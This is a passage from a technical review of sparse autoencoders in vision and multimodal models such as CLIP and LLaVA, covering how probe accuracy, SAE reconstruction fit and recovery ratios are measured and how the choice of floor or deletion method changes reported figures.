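According to Zhang and colleagues, the model fails to give answers that its activations support mostly because of its training data. LLaVA-1.5 reached 82.7% on ImageNet classes that occurred more than 10,000 times in its training data and 3.0% on classes that occurred fewer than 10 times. CLIP's accuracy showed no such relation to those counts. When the researchers trained only the connector to make LLaVA generate ImageNet labels, accuracy rose to 85.7%, level with CLIP's trained linear layer, so the language model could produce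 the right names when given suitable input from the connector.

The gap is smaller for common objects. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports 96.8% for a probe on LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, 95.8% after the connector, 91.0% for a probe on the response and 90.2% for the written answer. InstructBLIP, another multimodal model, falls from 95.0% for the probe on the response to 70.0% for the written answer. Multimodal models can also outperform their encoders. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, found that LLaVA did better than CLIP on difficult computer-generated images. That test offered four classes per image and used CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, which may not use all the information in CLIP's vectors.

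Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, extended the comparison to tasks that depend on visual detail more than on names. They joined each of four vision encoders to the language model Vicuna and trained only the connector, so the encoder tested alone was identical to the one in the multimodal model. In the matching tasks, one image has a marked point and a second has four candidates. The researchers had the encoder's vectors "choose" the candidate with the highest cosine similarity, with no training, while the multimodal model answered a multiple-choice question. Depth estimation was the only task for which they trained a readout. These are the accuracies with CLIP as the encoder:

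| Task | CLIP readout | Multimodal model | Same model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 0.384 | 0.297 | 0.298 |
| Matching points in the same scene | 0.532 | 0.181 | 0.245 |
| Judging which object is closer | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.618 |
| Matching parts by function | 0.295 | 0.171 | 0.149 |
| Matching art styles | 0.761 | 0.538 | 0.439 |
| Finding the odd object out | 0.503 | 0.328 | 0.307 |

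The real image improved the multimodal model's score by more than about two points only on art style. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because Fu and colleagues gave the encoder a suitable procedure for each task, whereas the multimodal model had to find the marked points, match them to letters and work out how to compare them. But they also applied their readouts to the connector's output and to the language model's layers, where the readouts mostly worked as well as on the encoder, apart from some sharp drops in the final layer. The loss therefore comes mainly from how the model uses the image tokens.

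Fine-tuning the language model helped most on these tasks, whereas tuning the connector was enough for classification. The difference makes sense if classification mainly requires linking a visual pattern to a name, while matching requires computing across several tokens. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) supports this explanation. On its abstract reasoning tasks, light tuning was enough for concepts with a meaning in words, but complex relations required changes to the core weights.

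Three papers from 2026 also found that models contain information their text answers don't convey. *VLMs Need Words* found that multimodal models compare things better when those things have names, even though probes find enough information in both cases. Teaching a model invented names for unfamiliar shapes closed much of the gap. *Anchored, Not Graded* averaged the 64 vision tokens that Qwen2.5-VL-3B passes to its language model and trained linear probes on them. The probes recovered one measure of a surface's slant almost perfectly (R² of 0.988), yet the model failed when asked about slant in words. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* recovered geometric measurements from frozen features, but the text output failed to convey those measurements.

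In the LLaVA-Gemma experiment, a probe score of 0.83 therefore does not indicate how often the model would answer correctly. Chen and colleagues did not report the model's own accuracy, which could be much lower for a small model choosing among 100 classes.

### Do features learned from text fit image tokens?

The dense activations of a LLaVA-type model hold plenty of information about an image, but an SAE trained on text may not represent them well. To isolate this question, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected CLIP's ViT-L/14 to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B through one linear layer and trained only that layer. Because the language model didn't change, the text-trained Gemma Scope SAEs fit it as well as before, and any misfit had to come from the image tokens. CLIP supplied 256 patch tokens per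 image, without the summary token.

At each layer, the researchers used 5,000 examples to measure the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the image tokens, and L0 as a fraction of all the SAE's features. For a third measure, on 1,000 examples, they removed features that were active on too many images or texts, took the three strongest that remained, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions strongly matched something in the picture. They used a text version of each example, with the relevant facts written out, as the reference.

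In the early layers, the SAEs reconstructed image tokens poorly and activated many features on them, and the descriptions seldom matched the picture. In later layers, the error and the number of active features fell, while the rate of matching descriptions rose steeply. All three measures levelled off around layer 18 of 26. The raw error depends partly on the size of the activations, which can change from layer to layer, but a change in size alone probably doesn't explain the pattern, because the three measures agree. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are expressed in the language model's own features only in its middle to late layers.

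The same relative depth in LLaVA-Gemma, whose language model has 18 layers, would be around layer 12. This is fairly consistent with Chen and colleagues getting matching descriptions by layer 10. Layer 6 is harder to reconcile with a simple link between fit and usefulness, because its features supported a good classifier even though text-trained SAEs would be expected to fit image tokens badly at that depth. Fine-tuning LLaVA-Gemma's language model may have aligned image tokens with text tokens at an earlier layer, but it may also have changed the model in ways that made the SAE fit it less well.

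Another approach is to train the SAE on the multimodal model's activations. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* did this for LLaVA-NeXT, so the features could adapt to image tokens from the start. However, such features have no existing descriptions from text, so researchers have to interpret them anew. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* instead started with text SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and trained them further on activations from LLaVA-More, a multimodal model with the same language backbone, using 50,000 questions about images. The table gives the share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain on held-out examples, across layers.

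| SAE training | Mean | Worst layer | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from text SAE, text tokens only | 0.5% | 3.7% | 3.2 million |
| Started from text SAE, image tokens only | 3.7% | 12.3% | 28.4 million |
| Started from text SAE, all tokens | 3.2% | 12.3% | 31.6 million |
| Random start, all tokens | 5.0% | 19.8% | 31.6 million |

Initializing the SAEs from text features helped, since random initialization gave the highest error after the same amount of training. Text directions must therefore be a reasonable first approximation for the multimodal model. Still, the image-token SAEs ended with about seven times the unexplained variance of the text-token SAEs, despite nearly nine times as much training data. Their feature directions changed most in the early layers and less in later ones, which fits the progression that Venhoff and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues did not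 do this extra training, so their SAE probably had a larger error on image tokens.

*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) also tested whether the model uses some of its features. Removing one direction associated with "above" at layer 7 lowered accuracy by 15.5 points on questions about that relation and by 0.1 points on general questions about images. Removing random features from the same layer lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. However, the study removed the directions only at text tokens and tested each on examples that activated it strongly, so the result does not prove that the model uses the features a probe reads from image tokens.

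### How a badly fitting SAE can still help a probe

A probe can classify from an SAE's features if the encoder's outputs differ between classes. Reconstruction also requires the decoder to rebuild everything else in the activation, including parts unrelated to the class.

Suppose the activations in the earlier toy example have a third coordinate that text never uses but that is large on image tokens, so the otter becomes (3, 1, 10) and the cat (3, 0.2, 10). The toy SAE, which has features for fur, water, metal and sand, has no direction for this coordinate. Its features therefore stay at (2.4, 0.4, 0, 0) for the otter and (2.4, 0, 0, 0) for the cat, but the squared errors rise from 0.72 and 0.40 to 100.72 and 100.40. The reconstruction misses 92% of each vector's squared length, yet the probe's rule, "otter if water exceeds 0.2", still classifies both correctly. Later layers that depended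 on the third coordinate would fail on the reconstruction.

An SAE may also activate many features on tokens unlike its training data, as in the early layers that Venhoff and colleagues studied. Each active feature provides a thresholded measurement of the activation, and a classifier trained on labels can combine hundreds of these measurements, whether or not the features' descriptions fit the image. This could explain the good scores at LLaVA-Gemma's layer 6.

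Conversely, an SAE can have a low reconstruction error and still lose information needed for classification. If another SAE rebuilds the fur and third coordinates exactly but drops the water coordinate, it gives (3, 0, 10) for both animals. Its squared error is less than 1% of each vector's squared length, but no probe on its features could tell the otter from the cat.

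## What does a recovery ratio measure?

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how well a classifier will do on sparse features, so researchers often report a recovery ratio, which is the score obtained from the features as a share of the original model's score. The "nearly 100%" that Chen and colleagues reported for LLaVA-Gemma is one such ratio. The percentage depends on which score counts as zero recovery, and researchers choose that score in several ways.

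### Raw, floor-corrected and loss-based ratios

The simplest version divides one score by the other:

$$R_{\text{raw}} = \frac{S_{\text{feat}}}{S_{\text{orig}}}$$

Here $S$ can be any score for which higher is better, such as accuracy or macro F1. The raw ratio counts only a score of zero as zero recovery, and even a classifier that guesses usually does better than that. The floor-corrected ratio therefore subtracts a floor from both scores:

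$$R_{\text{floor}} = \frac{S_{\text{feat}} - S_{\text{floor}}}{S_{\text{orig}} - S_{\text{floor}}}$$

This ratio is 0% when the features do no better than the floor and 100% when they match the original model. In the toy example of the otter and the cat, the original head classified both pictures as "cat" once reconstructions replaced the dense activations. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, so the raw ratio is 50%. But always answering "cat" would also give 50% accuracy, and with that as the floor, the ratio drops to 0%. Zero is the better summary here because the head no longer distinguished the two animals.

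The same formula can also take this form:

$$R_{\text{floor}} = 1 - \frac{S_{\text{orig}} - S_{\text{feat}}}{S_{\text{orig}} - S_{\text{floor}}}$$

The gap in the numerator does not depend on the floor. A lower floor makes the denominator larger, so the same gap looks smaller. Floor correction also gives the same result for accuracies and error rates. By contrast, the raw ratio is 0.83/0.85, or 97.6%, for accuracies but 0.15/0.17, or 88.2%, for the matching error rates.

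Substitution experiments often use the model's loss, for which lower is better. The researcher measures it with the original activations, with the SAE's reconstruction, and with the activations deleted:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{recon}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

This is the floor-corrected ratio again, with $S = -L$ and the damaged model as the floor.

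The idea is older than the current work on SAEs. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether a set of concepts is sufficient to reproduce a model's accuracy. They split the model into a first part, which produces activations, and a remaining part $h$. They scored each input $x$ on every concept to get a short vector $v(x)$, and then trained a mapping $g$ from those scores back to activations that $h$ can process. Their completeness score is

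$$\eta = \frac{\max_g \Pr[\,h(g(v(x))) \text{ is correct}\,] - a_r}{\Pr[\,f(x) \text{ is correct}\,] - a_r}$$

where $f$ is the whole model and $a_r$ the accuracy of random guessing. The score falls between a trained probe and substitution, because $g$ learns from labelled examples while $h$ stays as it was. In the toy case, $g$ could multiply the shrunken water coordinate by 2.5. The otter's value would rise from 0.4 to 1.0, the original head would again answer "otter", and completeness would be 100%, although plain substitution recovers nothing. A completeness score and a substitution ratio can thus differ widely for the same features, even with chance as the floor for both.

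### The LLaVA scores with different floors

Chen and colleagues published no losses, so only the first two formulas apply to their result. Two of their other baselines, the end-of-image probe and the ResNet, could serve as floors. The table shows how each would change the ratio, and how precise the ratio is. The rounding column gives the range of ratios compatible with scores rounded to two decimals. The last column gives the standard error in percentage points for 5,000 test pictures.

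| Floor | Floor's score | Recovery ratio | Range from rounding | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw ratio) | 0 | 97.6% | 96.5–98.8% | 0.9 |
| Random guessing | 0.01 | 97.6% | 96.4–98.8% | 0.9 |
| End-of-image probe | 0.48 | 94.6% | 91.9–97.3% | 1.9 |
| ResNet | 0.75 | 80.0% | 70.0–90.0% | 6.8 |

With 100 classes, chance is so low that subtracting it has no visible effect on the ratio. The correction would matter much more on a two-class task, where chance is 0.5 and the same scores would give 0.33/0.35, or 94.3%.

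With the ResNet's score as the floor, the ratio measures only how much of the vision transformer's advantage over an older kind of network survives in the features. The 80% result is informative for a researcher who cares about that advantage, but it would be a strange measure of what the SAE preserves, since the ResNet has no connection to LLaVA-Gemma. The end-of-image probe at least belongs to the same model, but it reads a single token, so using it as the floor attributes to the SAE whatever the other 576 tokens contribute. Neither score shows what would remain if the SAE's features carried no learned meaning. Features with random directions, put through the same pooling and classifier, would provide that floor, but Chen and colleagues did not report one.

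The recovery looks worse when measured by errors than in any of the first three rows. If the scores are close to accuracies, the vision transformer misclassifies 15% of the pictures and the feature classifier misclassifies 17%, which is 13% more errors. Comparing errors becomes more useful as the scores rise. Two classifiers with accuracies of 0.99 and 0.97 have a raw ratio of 98%, but the second makes three times as many mistakes.

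Chen and colleagues do not state the number of test pictures, but their training splits suggest 5,000 to 9,000. Treating each score as an accuracy, its standard error is $\sigma = \sqrt{S(1-S)/n}$, and for a ratio of separately tested classifiers the errors combine as

$$\text{SE}(R) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{feat}}^2 + R^2\sigma_{\text{orig}}^2 + (1-R)^2\sigma_{\text{floor}}^2}}{S_{\text{orig}} - S_{\text{floor}}}$$

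The ratio in the last row of the table is noisy because its denominator is small. When the floor is only ten points below the original score, a standard error of half a point in each score becomes nearly seven points in the ratio, and the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 93%. Even with 9,000 pictures, the ratio's standard error would be about five points. A high floor is a stricter test of the features, but measuring the ratio precisely then requires a much larger test set.

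The comparison is more precise if both classifiers classify the same pictures. Pictures that both get right or both get wrong contribute nothing to the gap, so its standard error is $\sqrt{(d - \delta^2)/n}$, where $\delta$ is the gap and $d$ is the share of pictures that exactly one of the two gets right. If $d$ is 10%, the standard error of the two-point gap with 5,000 pictures is 0.45 points, compared with 0.73 for separate test sets. Few papers report $d$, although anyone with both sets of predictions can easily calculate it.

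### A higher percentage for a much larger loss

With loss recovered, the floor comes from the damaged model, and the damage can differ enormously from one layer to the next. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on several parts of CLIP's ViT-B/32, a smaller model than LLaVA's encoder that uses 32-pixel patches. One set of SAEs reconstructs the output of the small per-token network in each layer. Deleting that output means that the layer adds nothing to the token at this step, while everything from earlier steps stays in place. These are their results for the first two layers at the same sparsity penalty, λ = 0.0001:

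| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the original model | 3.412 | 3.414 |
| Loss with the reconstruction | 3.501 | 4.521 |
| Loss with the output deleted | 4.339 | 16.305 |
| Increase caused by the SAE | 0.089 | 1.107 |
| Loss recovered | 90.35% | 91.42% |

The SAE at layer 1 has a slightly higher recovery percentage than the SAE at layer 0, but it increases the loss twelve times as much, even though it has 249 features active on an average token and the layer 0 SAE has only 57. CLIP's loss is higher with layer 1's reconstruction (4.521) than with layer 0's output deleted (4.339). Layer 1's percentage is still high because the ratio compares the reconstruction's increase of 1.1 with the increase of almost 13 caused by deleting that layer's output. Layer 1 has both the higher percentage and the larger increase in loss at all four sparsity penalties for which Joseph and colleagues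 list both layers.

Giving both layers the same floor removes the distortion, although the figures still depend on which floor that is:

| Loss used as the floor for both layers | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.339 (deletion at layer 0) | 90.4% | −19.7% |
| 6.908 (equal probability for 1,000 classes) | 97.5% | 68.3% |
| 16.305 (deletion at layer 1) | 99.3% | 91.4% |

Layer 0 is now ahead in every row. Layer 1's ratio could be 91%, 68% or negative without any change to the SAE or CLIP.

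The type of loss is partly unclear. Joseph and colleagues label it "CE", which normally stands for cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, but they do not specify the set of possible answers. In another table, for SAEs on the residual stream, they give a loss of 6.762 for the original CLIP and 6.908 after deletion. Since 6.908 is the natural logarithm of 1,000, that table probably uses the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the model assigning them equal probabilities after deletion. The losses near 3.41 must come from a different calculation or a different version of the model.

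If these losses are also cross-entropies, their increases can be converted into probabilities. The typical probability of the right answer (its geometric mean over pictures) falls by 9% with the layer 0 reconstruction and by 67% with the layer 1 reconstruction. The floor of 16.305 corresponds to a probability of about one in 12 million, which a model reaches only by being confidently wrong. With 1,000 classes, a model that gave every class the same probability for every picture would "recover" 73% of the loss at layer 1, so only the range from 73% to 100% would separate that model from an intact one.

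### Deleting with zeros or with the mean

One likely reason the deleted model does so much worse than guessing is that zero is an unusual value for the activations. The activation can be written as $x = \mu + (x - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average over many pictures. The later layers were trained with $\mu$ always present. Replacing $x$ with zeros removes both $x - \mu$, which carries the information about the particular picture, and $\mu$, which may be large and which later layers may need for any picture. Replacing $x$ with $\mu$ removes only $x - \mu$.

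The choice of floor matters for SAEs because their decoder has an offset, $b$, which can learn the constant. If no feature in an SAE is ever active and its reconstruction is always $b = \mu$, the SAE has failed completely. It recovers exactly 0% with the mean as the floor, but with zeros as the floor, its score depends on how much of the damage came from losing the constant. For example, if replacing layer 1's output with its mean raised CLIP's loss only to 5.0, the failed SAE would have a loss recovered of 88% by the usual formula. The real SAE, which scored 91.42% with zeros, would then score 30% with the mean. The 5.0 is hypothetical because Joseph and colleagues used zeros and did not report the loss with the mean.

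The average used in mean deletion can be taken over all tokens together or separately for each position in the picture, and the class token's average may differ from that of the patches. The average also depends on the dataset, since ImageNet contains more dogs than a collection of street photographs. It may also be a vector that no real picture produces. If activations lie on a ring, for example, their mean is in the empty middle. Some researchers avoid this by inserting the activations of another, randomly chosen picture. These are realistic but contain misleading information, so the loss can be higher than with mean deletion.

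These decisions also change what the reconstruction has to supply. With zeros, it must supply the constant and everything specific to the picture, while with the mean it must supply only what distinguishes the picture from an average one. If the inserted activations come from another picture of a dog, they already indicate a dog, and the reconstruction only has to add the breed. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this kind of dependence in research on circuits, which are small parts of a network thought to account for its behaviour on a task. Researchers test a circuit by deleting the rest of the model's computation and comparing the circuit's performance with the full model's. They report that the resulting faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the deletion method, so a score reflects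 the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. Their evidence concerns circuits, not SAEs, but a substitution ratio has the same structure, and the two layers of CLIP show the same sensitivity.

Zero deletion is still useful for comparing two SAEs that replace the same activations in the same model. $L_{\text{deleted}}$ and $L_{\text{orig}}$ are the same for both, so the ratio ranks them in the same order as their losses would. The ratio can be misleading when someone uses it to compare layers, models or parts of a layer, or reads 91% as nearly all of what the model does.

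### Ratios above 100%

The formulas allow ratios above 100%. Olson and colleagues' linear classifier on ImageNet did better with sparse features than with dense embeddings, giving a raw ratio of 102.7%.

The score can rise in a substitution experiment even though the original classifier stays fixed. An SAE trained on ImageNet pictures may drop parts of CLIP's activations that were useful for its far broader training data but are noise on ImageNet. A reconstruction can also correct a bias in the model by chance. Joseph and colleagues deliberately produced such a case with Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that often mislead a classifier. Switching off layer 2 SAE features associated with the background made CLIP less like the original model, because it removed something the original used, but raised accuracy from 68.81% to 71.95%, a raw ratio of 104.6%.

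A ratio above 100% is therefore a deviation, just as one below 100% is. It can also conceal losses on some pictures, because gains on others offset them in the average. In the Waterbirds run with the highest overall accuracy, accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures fell from 22.43% to 21.65%. Capping ratios at 100%, or averaging ratios above and below 100% across datasets, would hide these deviations.

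### Lost performance as training compute

A different approach does without a damaged model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) proposed to ask how much less computation would have been enough to train an ordinary model with the same loss as the one running on reconstructions. If $L(C)$ is the loss of models of the same family trained with compute $C$, the researcher finds the $C_{\text{eq}}$ for which $L(C_{\text{eq}}) = L_{\text{recon}}$ and reports $C_{\text{eq}}/C_{\text{orig}}$. Language models follow a fairly regular curve, $L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes. Solving it for both losses gives

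$$\frac{C_{\text{eq}}}{C_{\text{orig}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{orig}} - L_\infty}{L_{\text{recon}} - L_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Because $\alpha$ is small, a modest increase in loss corresponds to a large drop in equivalent compute. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a 5% increase in the removable part of the loss lowers the ratio to 1/1.05¹⁰, or 61%. With reconstructions from the largest SAE in that work, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

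The published CLIP models allow a rough version of this comparison for vision. Radford and colleagues trained them on the same data for the same number of passes, so each image encoder's training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights in its layers times the number of tokens per image. The table assumes a hypothetical SAE in ViT-L/14 that lowers the model's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy to that of a smaller model.

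| Accuracy after substitution | Model with the same accuracy | Raw ratio | Equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.3% | ViT-L/14 itself | 100% | 100% |
| 68.6% | ViT-B/16 | 91% | 22% |
| 63.2% | ViT-B/32 | 84% | 5% |

An SAE that recovers 84% of the accuracy would leave ViT-L/14 no better than a model whose image encoder took about an eighteenth of the computation to train. If accuracy fell by two points, from 75.3% to 73.3%, the raw ratio would be 97.3% and the equivalent compute would be about 63%, which we can estimate by interpolating between the first two rows on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, a gap as large as the one between LLaVA's features and its vision transformer would not be negligible on ImageNet. The scale does not directly measure losses on CIFAR-100, where accuracy may grow with compute at a different rate.

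Three models provide little basis for a curve, and they differ in patch size and width as well as in compute. Counting the text encoders would narrow the differences somewhat. The approach also requires a family of smaller models trained in the same way, which many vision models lack. Better training data can raise accuracy without extra compute, so the equivalent depends on the family the researcher picks. The approach also doesn't remove the differences between parts of a model. An SAE on one small step of one layer will usually lose less compute-equivalent performance than an SAE on the whole residual stream, because most of the information bypasses that step.

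### What to report alongside the ratio

The most useful addition to a recovery ratio is the scores used to calculate it. With $S_{\text{feat}}$, $S_{\text{orig}}$ and $S_{\text{floor}}$, readers can recalculate the ratio using a different floor, as the losses from CLIP's first two layers show. Each score also needs a description of how it was measured. The vision transformer's 0.85 lacks this description, and changing the formula can't make up for that.

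For substitution, a paper should specify which activations the SAE replaced, at which tokens, in how many layers at once, and what replaced them in the deleted model. The public model card *CLIP Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoint*, for example, describes an SAE for the last layer of a ViT-B/32, trained only on the class token. Leaving out the patch tokens is harmless at that layer, because CLIP's image embedding depends only on the class token there. At an earlier layer, the patch tokens would keep their dense activations and could later pass information to the class token, which would raise the ratio even if the SAE's reconstruction were no better. The card's model is a version of CLIP trained on DataComp, not OpenAI's original of the same size, so the name "CLIP ViT-B/32" alone does not identify the baseline. The card reports that the SAE explains 84% of the variance with 64 active features,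 but gives no accuracy or loss with the reconstruction in place.

A recovery ratio should be reported with sparsity, because allowing more active features nearly always improves recovery. With the weakest sparsity penalty, Joseph and colleagues' SAE for layer 1 recovers 99.52% of the loss, but it has 1,479 active features on average. That is nearly twice the 768 numbers in the activation vector it replaces, even if most of the SAE's features are zero.

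A paper also needs to report the number of test pictures, whether both classifiers saw the same ones, and how many pictures only one of them classified correctly. Vision research has no common standard for reporting these details yet. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng note the lack of a standard protocol for comparing vision SAEs and propose seven measures. They applied these to 60 SAEs trained on ImageNet activations from five vision transformers of the same size, and found that the results varied mainly with the choice of vision transformer. A difference between two papers' recovery ratios may therefore come more from the underlying models than from the SAEs.

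## How much accuracy survives when a vision model runs on its sparse features?

When sparse reconstructions replace activations in CLIP, the model keeps between about 75% and slightly over 100% of its accuracy. The result depends mostly on which tokens and layers the reconstructions replace. How closely they match the original activations is a weaker predictor.

### The first experiments on CLIP

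In 2024, Hugo Fry trained an SAE on the class token of CLIP's ViT-L/14. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) list his results as their baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*. With 26 features active on average, CLIP's contrastive loss was 1.775 on the SAE's reconstructions and 1.895 on the original activations. This loss is low when the model matches the pictures in a batch to the right texts, so the model did slightly better on the reconstructions. Sources disagree about which of ViT-L/14's 24 layers the SAE was trained on. Lim and colleagues list it under layer 11, while Joseph and colleagues place it at the final layer.

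SpLiCE, a method that Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues proposed in the same year, needs no autoencoder. It approximates CLIP's final image embedding $v$ with a sparse combination of the vectors $t_i$ that the text encoder gives to individual words:

$$v \approx \hat{v} = \sum_i w_i\, t_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \ \text{most } w_i = 0$$

The combination then replaces the image embedding in zero-shot classification. Accuracy stayed high even though the combination had low cosine similarity to the original embedding.

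This is possible because zero-shot classification uses only part of the embedding. CLIP ranks class a above class b when $(t_a - t_b)\cdot v$ is positive. Dividing by the length of $v$ doesn't affect the ranking, because the length is the same for every class. An error in the sparse combination $\hat{v}$ can therefore change the decision only through its component along $t_a - t_b$. Suppose two classes have the text vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the image embedding is (0.3, 0.1, 0.95). If the sparse combination is (0.3, 0.1, 0), its cosine similarity to the original is only 0.32, but the first class still scores higher by the same 0.2. With 100 classes, the differences between text vectors span at most 99 directions. The embedding of a "Base"-size CLIP model has 512 dimensions, so errors in at least 413 directions have no effect on the ranking.

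Lim and colleagues moved the replacement inside the vision transformer. Their PatchSAE has 49,152 features, of which an average of 149 are active per token, and runs on all 197 tokens of CLIP's ViT-B/16 at the output of the 11th of its 12 layers. On ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy fell from 68.25% with the original activations to 64.82% with the reconstructions, which is 95.0% of the original accuracy. With every feature switched off, accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, so the ratio is still 95.0% after correcting for chance. This is a fairly easy position for an SAE, because only one more layer can carry errors from one token to another.

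### Keeping the reconstruction error

Some experiments that look like substitution keep the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If $\hat{x}'$ is the reconstruction after a researcher has changed some features, the model receives

$$x' = \hat{x}' + (x - \hat{x})$$

The added term is the SAE's error on the unmodified activation. If no feature changes, $x'$ equals $x$, so the model behaves as before. Adding this term is a good way to study individual features, but it can't measure how much accuracy the SAE preserves.

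A footnote by Lim and colleagues mentions adding a "reconstruction score" when the SAE's output goes back into the model, which might refer to this error term. But adding back the full error would have kept accuracy at 68.25%. The drop to 64.82% suggests that their main figure comes from actually replacing the model's activations with the SAE's output.

Joseph and colleagues probably kept the SAE's reconstruction error in their feature-removal experiments with CLIP's ViT-B/32. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the unmodified model identified gender with 92.78% accuracy. When they switched off randomly chosen features in their stricter setting, accuracy stayed between 92.64% and 92.78% at every layer and for every kind of SAE they tested. Accuracy would hardly have stayed so stable if they had used the reconstructions without the error.

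The same caution applies to their test with typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture, such as "tiger" across a photograph of something else, and CLIP classifies the word. Joseph and colleagues switched off 495 features that responded to written text, about 1% of the SAE's features. Accuracy on three sets of attacked pictures rose from 0.66 to 0.72, from 0.63 to 0.67 and from 0.54 to 0.79, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points. If they added the SAE's reconstruction error back, that drop reflects only the removal of the text features and not any accuracy lost to reconstruction.

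### Keeping or removing a class's main features

Lim and colleagues also asked which features CLIP needs for classification. For each class, they counted how many patches in the training images activated each feature and ranked the features by that count. They then ran CLIP on reconstructions that used only the class's top k features, or all features except those.

Lim and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they kept more of a class's top features and fell as they removed more. Removing random features, or features common across the whole dataset, had little effect until they had removed many. They conclude that some features carry information that CLIP needs to tell classes apart.

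The removal results support this conclusion, though the random control is weak. On a token, 149 of the 49,152 features are active, so 100 randomly chosen features would include 0.3 active ones on average, and removing them changes almost nothing. The features common across the dataset are a fairer control because they are often active.

The accuracies from keeping only a class's features are harder to interpret, because Lim and colleagues appear to choose the features according to the picture's true class, which gives the model information about the correct answer. In the toy SAE for fur, water, metal and sand, such a rule might keep only water for otters and only fur for cats. The head could then classify a picture by which feature was left, even if every picture had contained equal amounts of water and fur.

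The same features can also support very different accuracies. Lim and colleagues compared CLIP with MaPLe, which adds a few trained tokens to CLIP without changing its original weights. On half of the classes in Flowers102, accuracy rose from 56.32% with CLIP to 88.07% with MaPLe, yet almost none of the most active features per class changed. MaPLe must have gained most of its accuracy from connecting existing features to the right class names. The exception was EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where accuracy rose from 42.61% to 73.07% and several new features per class became highly active.

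### When a reconstruction lowers the loss

Fry's SAE lowered CLIP's loss, and the same thing happened repeatedly in the experiments that Lim and colleagues ran to choose their settings.

| Model and layer | Tokens | L0 | Original loss | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, layer 11 (Fry) | Class token | 26 | 1.895 | 1.775 |
| Same, repeated by Lim and colleagues | Class token | 29 | 1.859 | 1.702 |
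| Same, ten times the sparsity penalty | Class token | 6 | 1.856 | 1.693 |
| Same, no sparsity penalty | Class token | 17,571 | 1.927 | 1.926 |
| ViT-B/16, layer 11 (PatchSAE) | All | 149 | 1.962 | 1.885 |
| ViT-B/16, layer 8 | All | 182 | 2.063 | 2.034 |
| ViT-B/16, layer 5 | All | 299 | 2.039 | 2.039 |

The original loss differs between runs on the same model, probably because the test batches differ, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. Without a sparsity penalty, the SAE reproduced the activations almost perfectly and the loss did not change. The squared error was more than twice as large with six active features as with 29, but the loss fell by about the same amount in both cases. The improvement must therefore come from what the sparse SAEs leave out.

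In *Prisma*, Joseph and colleagues found the effect in ViT-B/32 as well. It was clearest for TopK SAEs that kept 64 features and replaced only the class token, and it grew stronger in later layers. Some layers of DINO also showed it. They suggest that SAEs may remove noise from the activations, but they leave the mechanism open.

An SAE trained on ImageNet may lower the loss by dropping details that are only noise on that dataset, which could also explain ratios above 100%. A less interesting possibility is that sparse reconstructions make the model less confident, since cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 for one picture and 0.01 for another, which it misclassifies. Its average loss is 2.56. With reconstructions, the probabilities become 0.45 and 0.2, and in both cases some other answer scores higher. The average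 loss falls to 1.20, while accuracy drops from 50% to zero.

In PatchSAE, too, reconstructions lowered the contrastive loss, from 1.962 to 1.885, but also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.4 points. Less confident predictions could explain this, and so could the difference in task, since picking the right text within a batch may be easier than choosing among 1,000 classes. Either way, a lower loss after substitution doesn't mean the model classifies better. A researcher could test the confidence explanation by rescaling the original model's scores with a single constant, chosen to minimise its loss, and checking whether the reconstruction still gives a lower loss.

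An unchanged loss does not prove perfect recovery. For TopK SAEs with 64 active features on the residual stream of ViT-B/32, Joseph and colleagues report 100% of the loss recovered at all eleven layers they list, although the SAEs explain only 68% to 83% of the variance. The loss is 6.762 both before and after substitution. That is implausibly high for a working CLIP, since a model that gives 1,000 classes equal probability has a loss of 6.908, only slightly higher.

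A missing scale factor would explain these numbers. CLIP multiplies its cosine similarities by about 100 before converting them into probabilities. Without that step, the loss on C classes is approximately

$$L \approx \ln C - (\cos_{\text{right}} - \overline{\cos})$$

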